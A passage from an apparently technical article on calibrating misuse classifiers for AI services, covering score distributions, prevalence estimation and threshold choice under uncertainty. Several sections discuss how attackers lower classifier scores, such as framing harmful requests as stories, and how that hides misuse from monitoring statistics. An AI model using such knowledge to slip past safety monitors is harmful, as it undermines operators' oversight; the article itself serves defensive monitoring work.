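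The operator needs separate plots for benign and harmful requests, with the benign requests split further into short, medium and long prompts. Separate plots for each product, language and type of user are also worthwhile if there is enough traffic. If the lines for short and long prompts are both straight but one is higher, the scores are normally distributed within each length but not when the two are combined. With 1,000 scores, the highest point on the plot is at 3.29 on the normal scale, just beyond the running example's cut-off, so the operator needs many more than 1,000 scores for each plot.

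The most direct check is to compare the predicted false positive rate with the observed one at the proposed cut-off. For the running example, this is how many benign requests should score above 3.15 under each of the assumptions:

| Benign sample | Normal scores | 1% hard negatives | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 34 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 81 | 340 | 480 |

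With 1,000 requests, the results overlap too much to show whether the scores are normal. With 10,000, the check is fairly reliable. If the scores are normal, the number of false flags will be between 3 and 14 about 97% of the time, and a count of 30 or 40 would be strong evidence against the model. Measuring the false-flag rate takes more data, because the relative error depends on the number of flags. To get within about 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, the operator needs around 100 false flags, which takes about 120,000 benign requests. At a cut-off of 4.30, the same precision would take over 11 million.

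These numbers hold only if the requests are independent. Ten thousand prompts from fifty customers contain far less information than ten thousand independent ones, especially if one customer runs the same template all day. The sample should also come from real traffic, not from a test set of easy benign questions.

Real traffic is unlabelled, but when harm is rare the operator needs to label little of it. A sample of 10,000 requests at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 contains about one harmful request. A reviewer can read the ten or so requests that score above the cut-off and remove any that are harmful. Privacy rules may prevent this review. Faulkner and colleagues describe services where no person may look at users' inputs, and they tested whether a second model could judge the guard's decisions instead. Using the second model was often better than trusting the guard alone, but its accuracy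 varied sharply between datasets.

Fewer harmful examples are enough, because the cut-off usually falls in the middle of their distribution. With 400 harmful examples and a detection rate of 80%, the standard error is 2 percentage points. The difficulty is getting examples that cover the different forms attacks take. If all 400 are plainly worded, the measured miss rate will be close to the selected Gemini probe's 9% on short attacks and will not reflect the 42% it missed when attacks were written as stories.

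When the observed false positive rate at a cut-off is several times the predicted one, it is better to use the observed scores directly, or to fit a separate model to the tail, than to adjust the standard deviation until the two rates agree. The adjusted curve would match the observed rate at that cut-off but could still have the wrong slope there, and the slope determines the best cut-off.

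## Estimating the share of requests that are harmful

The cut-off formula also needs the prevalence π. AI companies publish counts of banned accounts and flagged requests, but converting these into a share of harmful requests requires knowing the total traffic and the classifier's two error rates. Operators can instead label a random sample of requests, though they need tens of thousands of labels if harmful requests are rare.

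### Published figures

Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports twice a year on banned accounts and child safety. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training rival models on Claude's answers. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the number of cases OpenAI passed to the authorities.

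| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million | Accounts banned for breaking any usage policy, term of service or regional restriction | January to June 2026 | Anthropic |
| 15,079 | Reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material | January to June 2026 | Anthropic |
| 832 | Accounts banned for malicious cyber activity and then analysed | March 2025 to March 2026 | Mishcon de Reya |
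| Over 16 million | Exchanges in distillation campaigns, from about 24,000 accounts | Published February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Over 200 | OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement | July to September 2026 | Rijo |

Each of these figures must be divided by a total to give a prevalence. Their definitions also differ widely. The first and third rows both count accounts banned by one company, but the first is more than 10,000 times larger, partly because it includes accounts banned for breaking any rule, such as the one against using Claude from an unsupported country. Someone banned for that may never have sent a harmful request.

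The detection method affects the counts too. Of the child-safety reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which recognises copies of images already on file, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Case studies are even less representative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber attacks to weapons development, but warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". Only one, a distillation case, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic cites those models' safeguards as a reason, but Fable 5 was also available for only part of the period.

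The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review for which the total number of chats is known. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the affected chats for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or roughly 1 for every 110,000 chats. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use. The count therefore falls from 1,197 to zero as the definition of harmful narrows. Under any definition, the review measures prevalence among contractors, which may differ greatly from prevalence among the public.

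### Requests, conversations and accounts

The share also depends on whether the operator counts requests, conversations or accounts. If everything that a harmful account sends is harmful, then

$$\text{share of requests} = \text{share of accounts} \times \frac{\text{requests per harmful account}}{\text{requests per average account}}$$

The distillation campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. On a hypothetical service with 10 million accounts averaging 100 exchanges each, the same campaigns would involve 0.24% of accounts but 1.6% of exchanges.

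A single customer can account for a large share of harmful requests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), says that Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to one customer that used Claude through its API. If the service handled a billion requests over the same period, this customer alone would bring the prevalence to 1 in 10,000, the value in the running example. Banning the customer would remove that share at once.

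The prevalence in the cut-off formula should be measured in the same unit that the classifier scores. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, conversations average 20 exchanges, and only two exchanges in each harmful conversation contain a harmful request. The prevalence is then 1 in 1,000 for a classifier that scores whole conversations and 1 in 10,000 for one that scores exchanges. The error weight has to use the same unit, because missing a whole conversation can do more harm than missing one exchange.

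Some requests are harmful only because of who sends them. According to 凤凰网, an administrator can mark security research as authorised, and Claude then treats attacks on the listed targets as legitimate. Policies against building rival AI models raise a similar problem. Ready (2026) reports in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic estimates its hidden safeguards against such work affect 0.03% of developers. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, objects that ordinary software companies increasingly do work that could fall under the policy. The 0.03% is a share of developers, so it can't be used as the share of requests that are harmful.

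### Why the flag rate is not the prevalence

Let q be the share of all requests that the classifier flags. Some of these are harmful requests that it catches and the rest are false flags:

$$q = \pi(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

At the running example's best cut-off of 3.15, the classifier flags about 890 requests in a million, although only 100 are harmful. An operator who used the flag rate as an estimate of prevalence would get a figure about nine times too high.

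A better classifier can lower the flag rate without any change in users' behaviour. The Anthropic cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Both figures depend on the classifiers and their thresholds as well as the traffic. In other experiments, the same team set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so that figure does not measure how often people in WildChat ask for harmful help.

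### Correcting for false flags

If the operator knows both error rates, the equation for q can be solved for π. Writing D for the detection rate, 1 − FNR, and collecting the terms in π gives

$$q - \text{FPR} = \pi(D - \text{FPR}), \qquad \hat{\pi} = \frac{q-\text{FPR}}{D-\text{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. It works well for common conditions. If a test detects 90% of cases, has an FPR of 2% and comes back positive for 10.8% of people, the corrected prevalence is 10%. If the FPR were actually 2.5%, the corrected prevalence would be 9.5%, which is close enough for most purposes.

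When harmful requests are rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the running example, q is 0.089% and the FPR is 0.081%. An operator who has measured the FPR to within 20%, which takes about 120,000 benign requests, can get an estimate of π anywhere from −1 to 3 in 10,000. Replacing a negative estimate with zero doesn't help, because a prevalence of zero makes the critical likelihood ratio β infinite, and the operator would then flag nothing.

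Estimating π to within half its true value would take about 2 million requests known to be benign, whereas labelling a random sample and counting the harmful requests would take only about 150,000 labels.

The operator can use a higher cut-off for estimating prevalence than for flagging. At 4.30, the classifier flags 47 requests in a million, and 38 of them are harmful, so a 20% error in the FPR changes the estimate by less than 5%. But the FPR is harder to measure there. If benign scores have the heavier tails described earlier, the FPR at 4.30 is 0.13% instead of the 0.0008% predicted by the normal curve. An operator who used the lower figure would estimate the prevalence at 35 in 10,000, which is 35 times too high.

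### An upper bound from the flag rate

A useful bound survives even when the FPR is unknown. False flags can only add to the flag rate, so q is at least πD, and therefore

$$\pi \le \frac{q}{D}$$

If Anthropic's cascade detected 80% of harmful requests in real traffic (an illustrative figure), its 0.05% flag rate would mean that at most 0.06% of requests were harmful. If it detected only 40%, the limit would be 0.125%. Both limits would apply only to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the subjects the cascade covers.

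Raising the cut-off tightens the bound but makes it depend more on the assumed detection rate. In the running example, the true prevalence is 0.01%. Suppose an operator calculates the bound on the assumption that harmful scores have a mean of 4:

| Cut-off | Bound if the mean is 4 | Bound if the mean is really 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3.15 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 4.30 | 0.012% | 0.005% |

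At a threshold of 4.30, disguised attacks lower the calculated upper limit to half the true prevalence. The limit at 3.15 is looser but still valid, because most flags there are false positives, which the disguise doesn't affect.

### Random audits

Labelling a random sample of all traffic gives an estimate of the harmful share without requiring a detection rate. Al Labadi and colleagues distinguish this kind of sampling from drawing separate samples of sick and healthy people, which can be used to estimate a test's error rates but not prevalence. A test set of 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts likewise can't be used to estimate the share of requests that are harmful, because its developers chose the proportions.

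If a fraction π of requests is harmful, the chance that n independent requests contain no harmful one is (1−π)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound after a clean audit:

$$\pi_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ruling out a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 labels with no harmful case among them. At a minute each, that is 500 hours of reading. Even if the prevalence is only 1 in 100,000, there is a 26% chance that the sample contains at least one harmful request. After one harmful case, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the operator needs about 47,000 labels in total to rule out 1 in 10,000.

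An audit should sample the unit the operator wants to measure. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and receives a billion requests, of which 100,000 are harmful and all come from one customer. A random sample of 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful request, but a random sample of 30,000 accounts has only a 0.3% chance of including that customer.

When the labelled sample is small, prior judgement can inform the estimate. Al Labadi and colleagues represent this judgement with a beta distribution, which is convenient because a beta(a, b) prior becomes beta(a + x, b + n − x) after x harmful cases in n labels. For example, a beta(1, 9,999) prior has a mean of 1 in 10,000, which falls to 1 in 40,000 after 30,000 labels with no harmful cases. A beta(10, 99,990) prior has the same mean but expresses more confidence, so the same labels lower the mean only to 1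 in 13,000.

To choose the prior, they suggest naming a range that almost certainly contains the prevalence and taking a point such as the midpoint as the most likely value. This works for their example, a disease that affects between 60% and 70% of patients. For a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the midpoint is about 1 in 2,000, which is half the top of the range but 500 times the bottom. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 32,000, which is a better starting point when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

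### Audits weighted towards high scores

A random audit spends nearly all its labels on obviously harmless requests. The operator can instead label high-scoring requests more often and correct for the difference. If request i has a known probability $p_i$ of entering the audit, and $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one, the estimate is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{audit}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

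where N is the total number of requests. A harmful request that had a 1 in 160 chance of selection thus stands for 160. With 10,000 labels and a million requests from the running example, the operator could divide the work like this:

| Score | Requests | Harmful | Labels | Weight per label | Harmful requests expected in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.15 | 890 | 80 | 890 | 1 | 80 |
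| 2 to 3.15 | 21,950 | 18 | 3,000 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Below 2 | 977,160 | 2 | 6,110 | 160 | 0.01 |

The standard error of the estimated number of harmful requests is about 22, compared with 100 for a simple random audit of the same size. This gain depends on the classifier giving most harmful requests high scores. Even if none of the 6,110 labelled low-scoring requests is harmful, that band could still contain up to 480 harmful requests. To rule out a large group of attacks that the classifier misses, the operator needs to label about as many low-scoring requests as a random audit would require.

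Operators who label only flagged requests can estimate π by multiplying the precision by the flag rate and dividing by the detection rate. In the running example, 80 harmful requests among the flags and a detection rate of 80% correctly give 100 in a million. But if attackers lower their mean score to 2, the classifier catches only about 12 of the 100. Dividing by the old detection rate then gives about 16, so misuse seems to have fallen when attackers have only become better at hiding. Operators can't estimate the new detection rate from flagged requests alone, because those include none of the harmful requests the classifier missed.

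Anthropic's review of contractor chats has the same limitation, because reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged can't show how many harmful ones it missed. Staff also read a random 30 of the 378 transcripts flagged in safety testing. They found none that were clearly concerning, but at 95% confidence the full group could still contain up to about 34 such transcripts.

### Estimating prevalence from unlabelled scores

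If the operator already knows how benign and harmful requests score, the scores of new traffic contain information about the mix, even without labels. Patrone and Kearsley (2020), in *Classification Under Uncertainty*, use this idea for Covid-19 antibody tests. They write the distribution of all measurements r as a mixture:

$$Q(r) = (1-\pi)N(r) + \pi P(r)$$

where N and P are the distributions for people who have never had the disease and people who have. The method counts the share of new samples that fall in some region, such as above a cut-off, and applies the same correction as Rogan and Gladen's. It then redraws the boundary between positive and negative results using the estimated prevalence. For cases where only a range for π is available, they set aside the samples whose classification depends on where in the range it lies.

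Any region works in principle, but some give much more precise estimates of π. In the running example, with a million requests and perfectly known score distributions, the standard error of the estimate is 37% of π at a cut-off of 3.15 and 18% at 4.30.

A method that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published in 2002 uses every score instead of a single cut-off. Suppose a classifier's probabilities $p_i$ are calibrated for data in which a share $\pi_0$ is harmful. The operator guesses a new prevalence π and adjusts each probability to it:

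$$p_i' = \frac{\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,p_i}{\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,p_i + \frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_0}\,(1-p_i)}$$

The operator uses the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next guess and repeats the calculation until the guess stops changing. In the running example, this lowers the standard error to about 16%, only slightly below the standard error with a cut-off of 4.30.

Lipton, Wang and Smola developed a version for several categories in 2018. It needs only the classifier's decisions and a table of how often it confuses one category with another. If $C_{ij}$ is the share of requests truly in category j that the classifier assigns to category i, the observed shares are

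$$q_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

and the operator solves these equations for the true shares $\pi_j$. With two categories, this is Rogan and Gladen's correction again. The answer becomes unstable if the classifier can barely tell two categories apart, such as biology homework and early questions about a weapon.

All these methods assume that the mix of harmful and benign requests can change but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. For antibody tests, researchers could take their negative samples from blood collected before the pandemic. AI companies have no period when they can be sure that nobody was misusing their systems. Patrone and Kearsley also caution that training samples may not represent the people who later take the test.

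When harm is rare, small changes in benign traffic can distort the estimated prevalence. Suppose new customers change the traffic so that 1 in 1,000 benign requests is a hard negative, and these hard negatives have a mean score of 2.5. At a cut-off of 3.15, the estimated prevalence rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4.2 in 10,000, although misuse hasn't changed.

Calculating the estimate at several cut-offs gives a partial check. The same new customers would produce an estimate of about 8 in 10,000 at a cut-off of 2, but 1.9 in 10,000 at a cut-off of 4.30. With a million requests, that gap would be far larger than chance could explain, so the operator would know that something besides the prevalence had changed. But the check can miss changes in the harmful group, which is much smaller. If attackers lower their mean score from 4 to 3, the three estimates fall to between 0.25 and 0.86 in 10,000, too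 close together to distinguish reliably with the same number of requests.

### Unreliable labels

Human reviewers make the same two kinds of error as classifiers, and false positives again distort the estimate more when harm is rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1 benign request in 1,000 as harmful. In a random audit of 30,000 requests at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, they produce about 30 false positives alongside 3 true ones, and the audit overestimates the prevalence elevenfold. Missing a fifth of harmful requests would lower the estimate by only a fifth. A second, more careful review of the 33 positive labels takes little time and removes most of the overestimate, but it can't settle cases where reviewers disagree about what the policy forbids.

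Appeals provide some evidence of wrong bans, but people who appeal are not representative of everyone banned. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026 and 42,000 reversals. The reversals are about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans. The share of all bans that were wrong could be well above 0.4%, since many wrongly banned people may not have appealed. It could also be below 11%, since people with good grounds are more likely to appeal.

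AI companies increasingly use language models to label conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This needs little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

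At a false-positive rate of 1% on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. An operator estimating the prevalence of either group would need to use that group's detection rate. But at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, nearly all flags would be false, so the operator could learn almost nothing from the raw flag rate about how common harm was.

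The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, which can also be wrong. If half of the stronger classifier's flags were mistakes, self-assessment's detection rate on the harmful half could be from 56% to 100%. The 78% also excludes harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, and some of those may count as false positives when self-assessment catches them. 凤凰网 notes that self-assessment learned from a stronger model's labels and may miss the same kinds of harm as that model. If so, its detection rate across all harmful conversations is probably below 78%.

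The number of confirmed cases also depends on the model's size. 凤凰网 reports that in tests on four models at the same FPR, the detection rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. A company that replaced the smallest with the largest and reviewed every flag could therefore report six times as many confirmed cases without any increase in misuse.

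## Choosing a cut-off when the share is uncertain

Even after an audit, an operator may know the prevalence only as a range, say from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. In the running example, the best cut-off is 3.73 at the lower end and 2.58 at the upper end, but the classifier needs a single cut-off. To minimize expected cost, the operator can put the average of the possible prevalences into the formula and ignore how widely they are spread. Other aims, such as limiting the worst outcome, lead to different cut-offs, one of which is unusable.

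### Why the average is enough

The expected cost per request can be rearranged as

$$R(c,\pi) = \text{FPR}(c) + \pi\,[\,k\,\text{FNR}(c) - \text{FPR}(c)\,]$$

At a given cut-off, k and the two error rates are constants, so the cost is a straight line in π. The average height of a straight line is its height at the average, and therefore

$$E[R(c,\pi)] = \text{FPR}(c) + E[\pi]\,[\,k\,\text{FNR}(c) - \text{FPR}(c)\,] = R(c, E[\pi])$$

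Since this equality holds at every cut-off, the cut-off that minimises the right-hand side also minimises the left. The best cut-off is therefore the one that would be best if the prevalence were known to be E[π]. This result does not require normal scores. If the scores are normal with equal spreads, the operator uses the earlier formula with β = (1−E[π])/(k E[π]).

The result is less surprising for a single request. Suppose the operator thinks π is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10,000. The chance that the next request is harmful is then 1 in 10,000, as it would be if the operator knew π was 1 in 10,000, so the decision should be the same.

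For the range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, one reasonable choice is a log-uniform distribution, which makes π as likely to be in the lower tenfold part of the range as in the upper one. For a range from a to b, its mean is

$$E[\pi] = \frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)} = \frac{0.00099}{4.605} = 2.15 \text{ in } 10{,}000$$

This gives a β of 46.5 and a cut-off of 2 + ln(46.5)/4, or 2.96. The middle of the range on a log scale is 1 in 10,000, which would give a cut-off of 3.15. Using 3.15 instead of 2.96 raises the average loss by 7%, from about 4,750 to 5,070 per million requests.

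Values above 1 in 10,000 account for 91% of this mean, so the upper end of the range deserves the most scrutiny. Raising that end to 1 in 100 lowers the cut-off to 2.48, while reducing the lower end by the same factor, to 1 in a million, raises the cut-off only to 3.06.

Spread can still affect the cut-off indirectly by changing the mean. If ln π is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the mean of π is e^{s²/2} times its median. An operator who becomes less certain but keeps the same median should therefore lower the cut-off by s²/(2d). If 90% of the probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, s is 1.40 and the cut-off falls from 3.15 to 2.91.

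The proof also assumes that the error rates don't change with π. If misuse is more common in periods when attackers are better at disguising it, the average of π × FNR is larger than the product of the two averages, so the calculation understates the expected loss from misses.

### An uncertain error weight

If k is uncertain too, the expected cost is

$$E[R(c)] = E[k\pi]\,\text{FNR}(c) + (1-E[\pi])\,\text{FPR}(c)$$

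so the operator needs the average of the product kπ:

$$\beta = \frac{1-E[\pi]}{E[k\pi]}, \qquad E[k\pi] = E[k]\,E[\pi] + \text{Cov}(k,\pi)$$

The covariance is positive if k tends to be high when π is high, and negative if it tends to be low. Suppose π has the log-uniform distribution above and k has one between 10 and 1,000, with a mean of 215. The best cut-off then depends on how the two are related:

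| Relation between k and π | Average of kπ | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| k falls in proportion as π rises | 0.010 | 3.15 |
| Independent | 0.046 | 2.77 |
| k rises in proportion to π | 0.109 | 2.56 |

The first row applies when the operator has a firm estimate of total yearly harm but doesn't know how many requests cause it. It also roughly applies when the operator is unsure how broadly to define "harmful", since a broader definition adds many requests that each do little damage. The third row is more plausible after the release of a much more capable model, which could attract more attackers and give each of them more help.

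When the cost of a false flag is uncertain, the operator should average the costs in dollars and then divide the average cost of a miss by the average cost of a false flag. Averaging k can give the wrong weight, because k is a ratio. Suppose a miss costs $1,000 and a false flag is equally likely to cost $1 or $100. The possible values of k are 1,000 and 10, with an average of 505. But the average false flag costs $50.50, so the weight that minimises expected cost is 1,000/50.5, or about 20. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the average k gives a cut-off of 2.75, while the correct weight gives 3.56.

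### A distribution for the cut-off itself

Al Labadi and colleagues instead put probability distributions on the prevalence and on the parameters of the two score distributions, and derive a distribution for the best cut-off. They then pick the cut-off with the highest relative belief ratio, which is its probability density after seeing the data divided by its density before.

In one simulated example, Al Labadi and colleagues drew 25 scores from N(0,1) and 20 from N(1,1). The true prevalence was 0.4 and both errors had equal weight, so the best cut-off was 0.905. They estimated it at 0.715, and the data supported values from 0.316 to 1.228. The distribution of the cut-off had such long tails that they had to compress the scale before computing it. The 45 scores left the cut-off very uncertain, but the error in the estimate did almost no harm in this case. Under the true distributions, a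 cut-off of 0.715 gives an error rate of 29.7%, compared with 29.5% at the best cut-off.

An estimate from such a distribution may not minimise expected cost, because the distribution shows how likely each cut-off is to be the best one but not the extra cost of using it when it isn't. In the running example, if π is log-uniform, the best cut-off is spread almost evenly between 2.58 and 3.73. Its mean and median are both 3.15, but 2.96 has the lowest expected cost. At 3.15, the extra cost is about 7,900 per million requests if π is at the top of its range, but only about 520 if it is at the bottom.

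The relative belief ratio causes further problems when harm is rare. If the operator knows the score distributions but has no data on π, beliefs about the cut-off don't change, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and can't be used to choose a cut-off. If the operator labels 30,000 random requests and finds none harmful, the ratio is highest at a prevalence of zero, and a system using the corresponding cut-off would flag nothing. A cut-off based on the mean of π stays finite because the mean is still above zero.

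Al-Labadi and colleagues point out that their estimates don't depend on the scale used, whereas the average of a set of cut-offs changes if the scores are transformed. The mean-prevalence rule also avoids that problem, because it averages costs rather than cut-offs.

### When the spread does matter

The straight-line argument fails if reviewers can act on only a limited number of flags. Suppose they can handle 1,000 requests in every million and always take those with the highest scores. The effective cut-off then rises from 3.09 when π is 1 in 100,000 to 3.44 when π is 1 in 1,000, because harmful requests fill more of the 1,000 places. Without a limit, the best cut-off falls as π rises. With the limit, the share of harmful requests that reviewers miss depends on π, so the cost is no longer linear in π and its average depends on the whole distribution of π.

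When a workforce can process only K cases, the system should present the best possible set of K, which Provost and Fawcett treat as a separate problem in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, suggest that overwhelmed operators should assign a higher cost to false alarms, which raises the threshold. If they have to keep increasing that cost, ignoring the detector eventually becomes the best policy, and the organisation needs more staff or a better detector.

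The spread of possible prevalences also matters to an operator who particularly wants to avoid large losses. All the requests in a year share the same prevalence, so handling more of them doesn't average out this uncertainty. If the operator minimises the expected square of the loss, which gives bad years extra weight, the best cut-off under the log-uniform distribution falls from 2.96 to 2.83. If π were known to be 2.15 in 10,000, the best cut-off would stay at 2.96.

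In a third case, the operator can learn about π and change the threshold later. The priors beta(1, 9,999) and beta(10, 99,990) from the discussion of audits have the same mean, 1 in 10,000, and so the same initial cut-off of 3.15. After 30,000 labels with no harmful case, the cut-off rises to 3.50 under the first prior but only to 3.22 under the second, which is narrower. An audit is more useful when the prior is wider. Under the log-uniform prior, an operator who could find out π exactly before setting the threshold would have an average loss equivalent to about 4,010 false flags per million requests, instead of 4,750. An audit of π can therefore reduce the average loss by at most about 740 false flags per million requests.

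The operator can also postpone the decision for only some requests, as Patrone and Kearsley do by sending uncertain samples for further tests. In the running example, the system would flag scores above 3.73, pass those below 2.58 and take a second look at the rest, about 4,900 requests in a million. Patrone and Kearsley's loss function assigns no loss to the extra tests. If π is 1 in 10,000 and the second look is always right, it reduces the loss by about 1,900 units compared with a single cut-off of 3.15. The second look is therefore worthwhile only if examining one request adds less than about 0.4 of the loss from a false flag.

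### Planning for the worst case

An opponent who can influence π gives the operator a reason to stop averaging. A minimax rule chooses the cut-off whose highest possible cost is as low as possible. Because the cost is a straight line in π, its highest value is always at one end of the range. If π could be anything from 0 to 1, the two ends cost FPR(c) and k FNR(c), and the larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

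$$1 - \Phi(c) = 100\,\Phi(c-4)$$

The solution is a cut-off of about 1.03, which flags 15% of benign requests and gives a loss of about 151,000 per million requests whatever the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, flagging nothing would give a loss of 10,000. The cut-off of 1.03 would be the best choice if 32% of requests were harmful, which would require attackers to send about 480,000 requests for every million benign ones.

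Cárdenas and colleagues assume that the intruder knows the operator's estimate of the attack rate, the ROC curve and the costs, and can choose any attack rate within an interval around that estimate. If the rate that makes the two costs equal lies inside the interval, the operator uses the corresponding threshold. Otherwise one end of the interval is always worse for the operator, and Cárdenas and colleagues expect this to be the upper end in most practical cases. For the interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the rule gives a cut-off of 2.58.

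The rest of the interval then has no influence on the cut-off. An operator who is nearly sure that π is about 1 in 100,000, but can't exclude 1 in 1,000, would still choose 2.58. If the operator can't exclude 1 in 100 either, the cut-off falls to 2.00. The rule therefore depends heavily on the upper end of the interval, which is the hardest number to justify.

Cárdenas and colleagues give an example in which planning for the worst case makes sense. A network operator runs a trial of "watchdog" nodes that report other nodes for failing to forward data. Selfish nodes have a reason to behave as deceptively as possible during the trial, so that the watchdogs' reports disagree and the operator abandons the scheme. But people who misuse an AI system usually want answers, and they have little reason to choose the request volume that most increases the operator's error total.

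Their model also lets the intruder evade the detector in a fraction of attacks. If 10% of harmful requests in the running example were undetectable at any cut-off, the cost at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 would rise from 12,700 to 21,900 per million requests. The best cut-off would rise only from 2.58 to 2.60, because no cut-off can catch those requests.

### Minimising regret

Minimax regret is less extreme. The regret of a cut-off at a given prevalence is its cost minus the lowest cost achievable if π were known:

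$$\text{regret}(c,\pi) = R(c,\pi) - \min_{c'} R(c',\pi)$$

The minimum of many straight lines curves downwards, so a straight line minus that minimum curves upwards. The largest regret is therefore also at one end of the range, and the best compromise makes the regret equal at both ends. For the interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the best compromise is a cut-off of 2.84, where the regret at each end is about 1,870 per million requests.

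The table compares five cut-offs. The middle columns give the regret per million requests, and the last gives the average total cost if π is log-uniform.

| Choice | Cut-off | Regret at 1 in 100,000 | Regret at 1 in 10,000 | Regret at 1 in 1,000 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case in the interval | 2.58 | 4,590 | 2,980 | 0 | 6,660 |
| Minimax regret | 2.84 | 1,870 | 680 | 1,870 | 4,890 |
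| Mean prevalence | 2.96 | 1,200 | 240 | 3,740 | 4,750 |
| Middle of the range on a log scale | 3.15 | 520 | 0 | 7,900 | 5,070 |
| Lower end of the range | 3.73 | 0 | 1,230 | 26,600 | 8,530 |

Compared with the mean-prevalence rule, minimax regret raises the average cost by only 3% and halves the regret if misuse is as common as 1 in 1,000. It is therefore a reasonable choice for an operator who can justify a range for the share of harmful requests but not a probability distribution over that range. Like the worst-case rule, though, it depends entirely on the ends of the range.

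For a tenfold error in π, regret in absolute units is a better guide here than percentage regret, because a missed harmful request does the same harm whether misuse is common or rare. If an operator uses a cut-off of 3.15 and π is really 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is about 60% above the lowest achievable loss of about 12,700. If π is really 1 in 100,000, it is about 110% above a minimum of about 490. The percentage is larger in the second case, but the first mistake adds about fifteen times as much loss. Minimising the largest percentage would give a cut-off of 3.22.

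At the lower end of the range, all of these cut-offs except 3.73 do worse than flagging nothing, some slightly and some by a lot. Flagging nothing gives a loss of 1,000 per million requests at that prevalence. The cut-off of 2.96 beats flagging nothing only if π is above about 1 in 55,000, and 2.58 does so only if π is above about 1 in 18,000.

### Comparing thresholds on a graph

Some operators will want to see how each threshold performs across the whole range before committing to a rule. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, propose a graph whose horizontal axis combines the prevalence with the error weight:

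$$x = \frac{k\pi}{k\pi + 1 - \pi} = \frac{1}{1+\beta}$$

The vertical axis shows the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every request wrong. Each threshold is drawn as a straight line from its false positive rate at x = 0 to its miss rate at x = 1. Never flagging is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and always flagging is the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0). At any x, the threshold with the lowest line is best, and the lowest parts of all the lines form the lower envelope.

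The graph makes it easy to see when a classifier is worse than no classifier. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published experiment on sonar data, which had tested methods at cost ratios up to 10 to 1. One method's classifiers beat both diagonals only when x was between 0.28 and 0.75. At ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, giving every case the same answer would have cost less.

Rare harm is hard to show on this axis. The interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 becomes x from 0.001 to 0.091, so the whole range of interest falls in the leftmost tenth of the plot. Drummond and Holte considered a logarithmic scale unnecessary because x always lies between 0 and 1, but a plot for a misuse classifier needs one, or at least an enlarged view of the left end.

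The area under a cost curve is also a poor summary here, because it treats all values of x as equally likely. For a single threshold, the area is the average of the two error rates, so minimising it gives the same cut-off as Youden's index, which is 2 in the running example. Drummond and Holte allow the user to weight x by a probability distribution instead. With the log-uniform distribution for π, this gives a cut-off of 2.97 rather than 2.96. The two differ slightly because the vertical axis shows cost divided by a maximum cost that changes with π.

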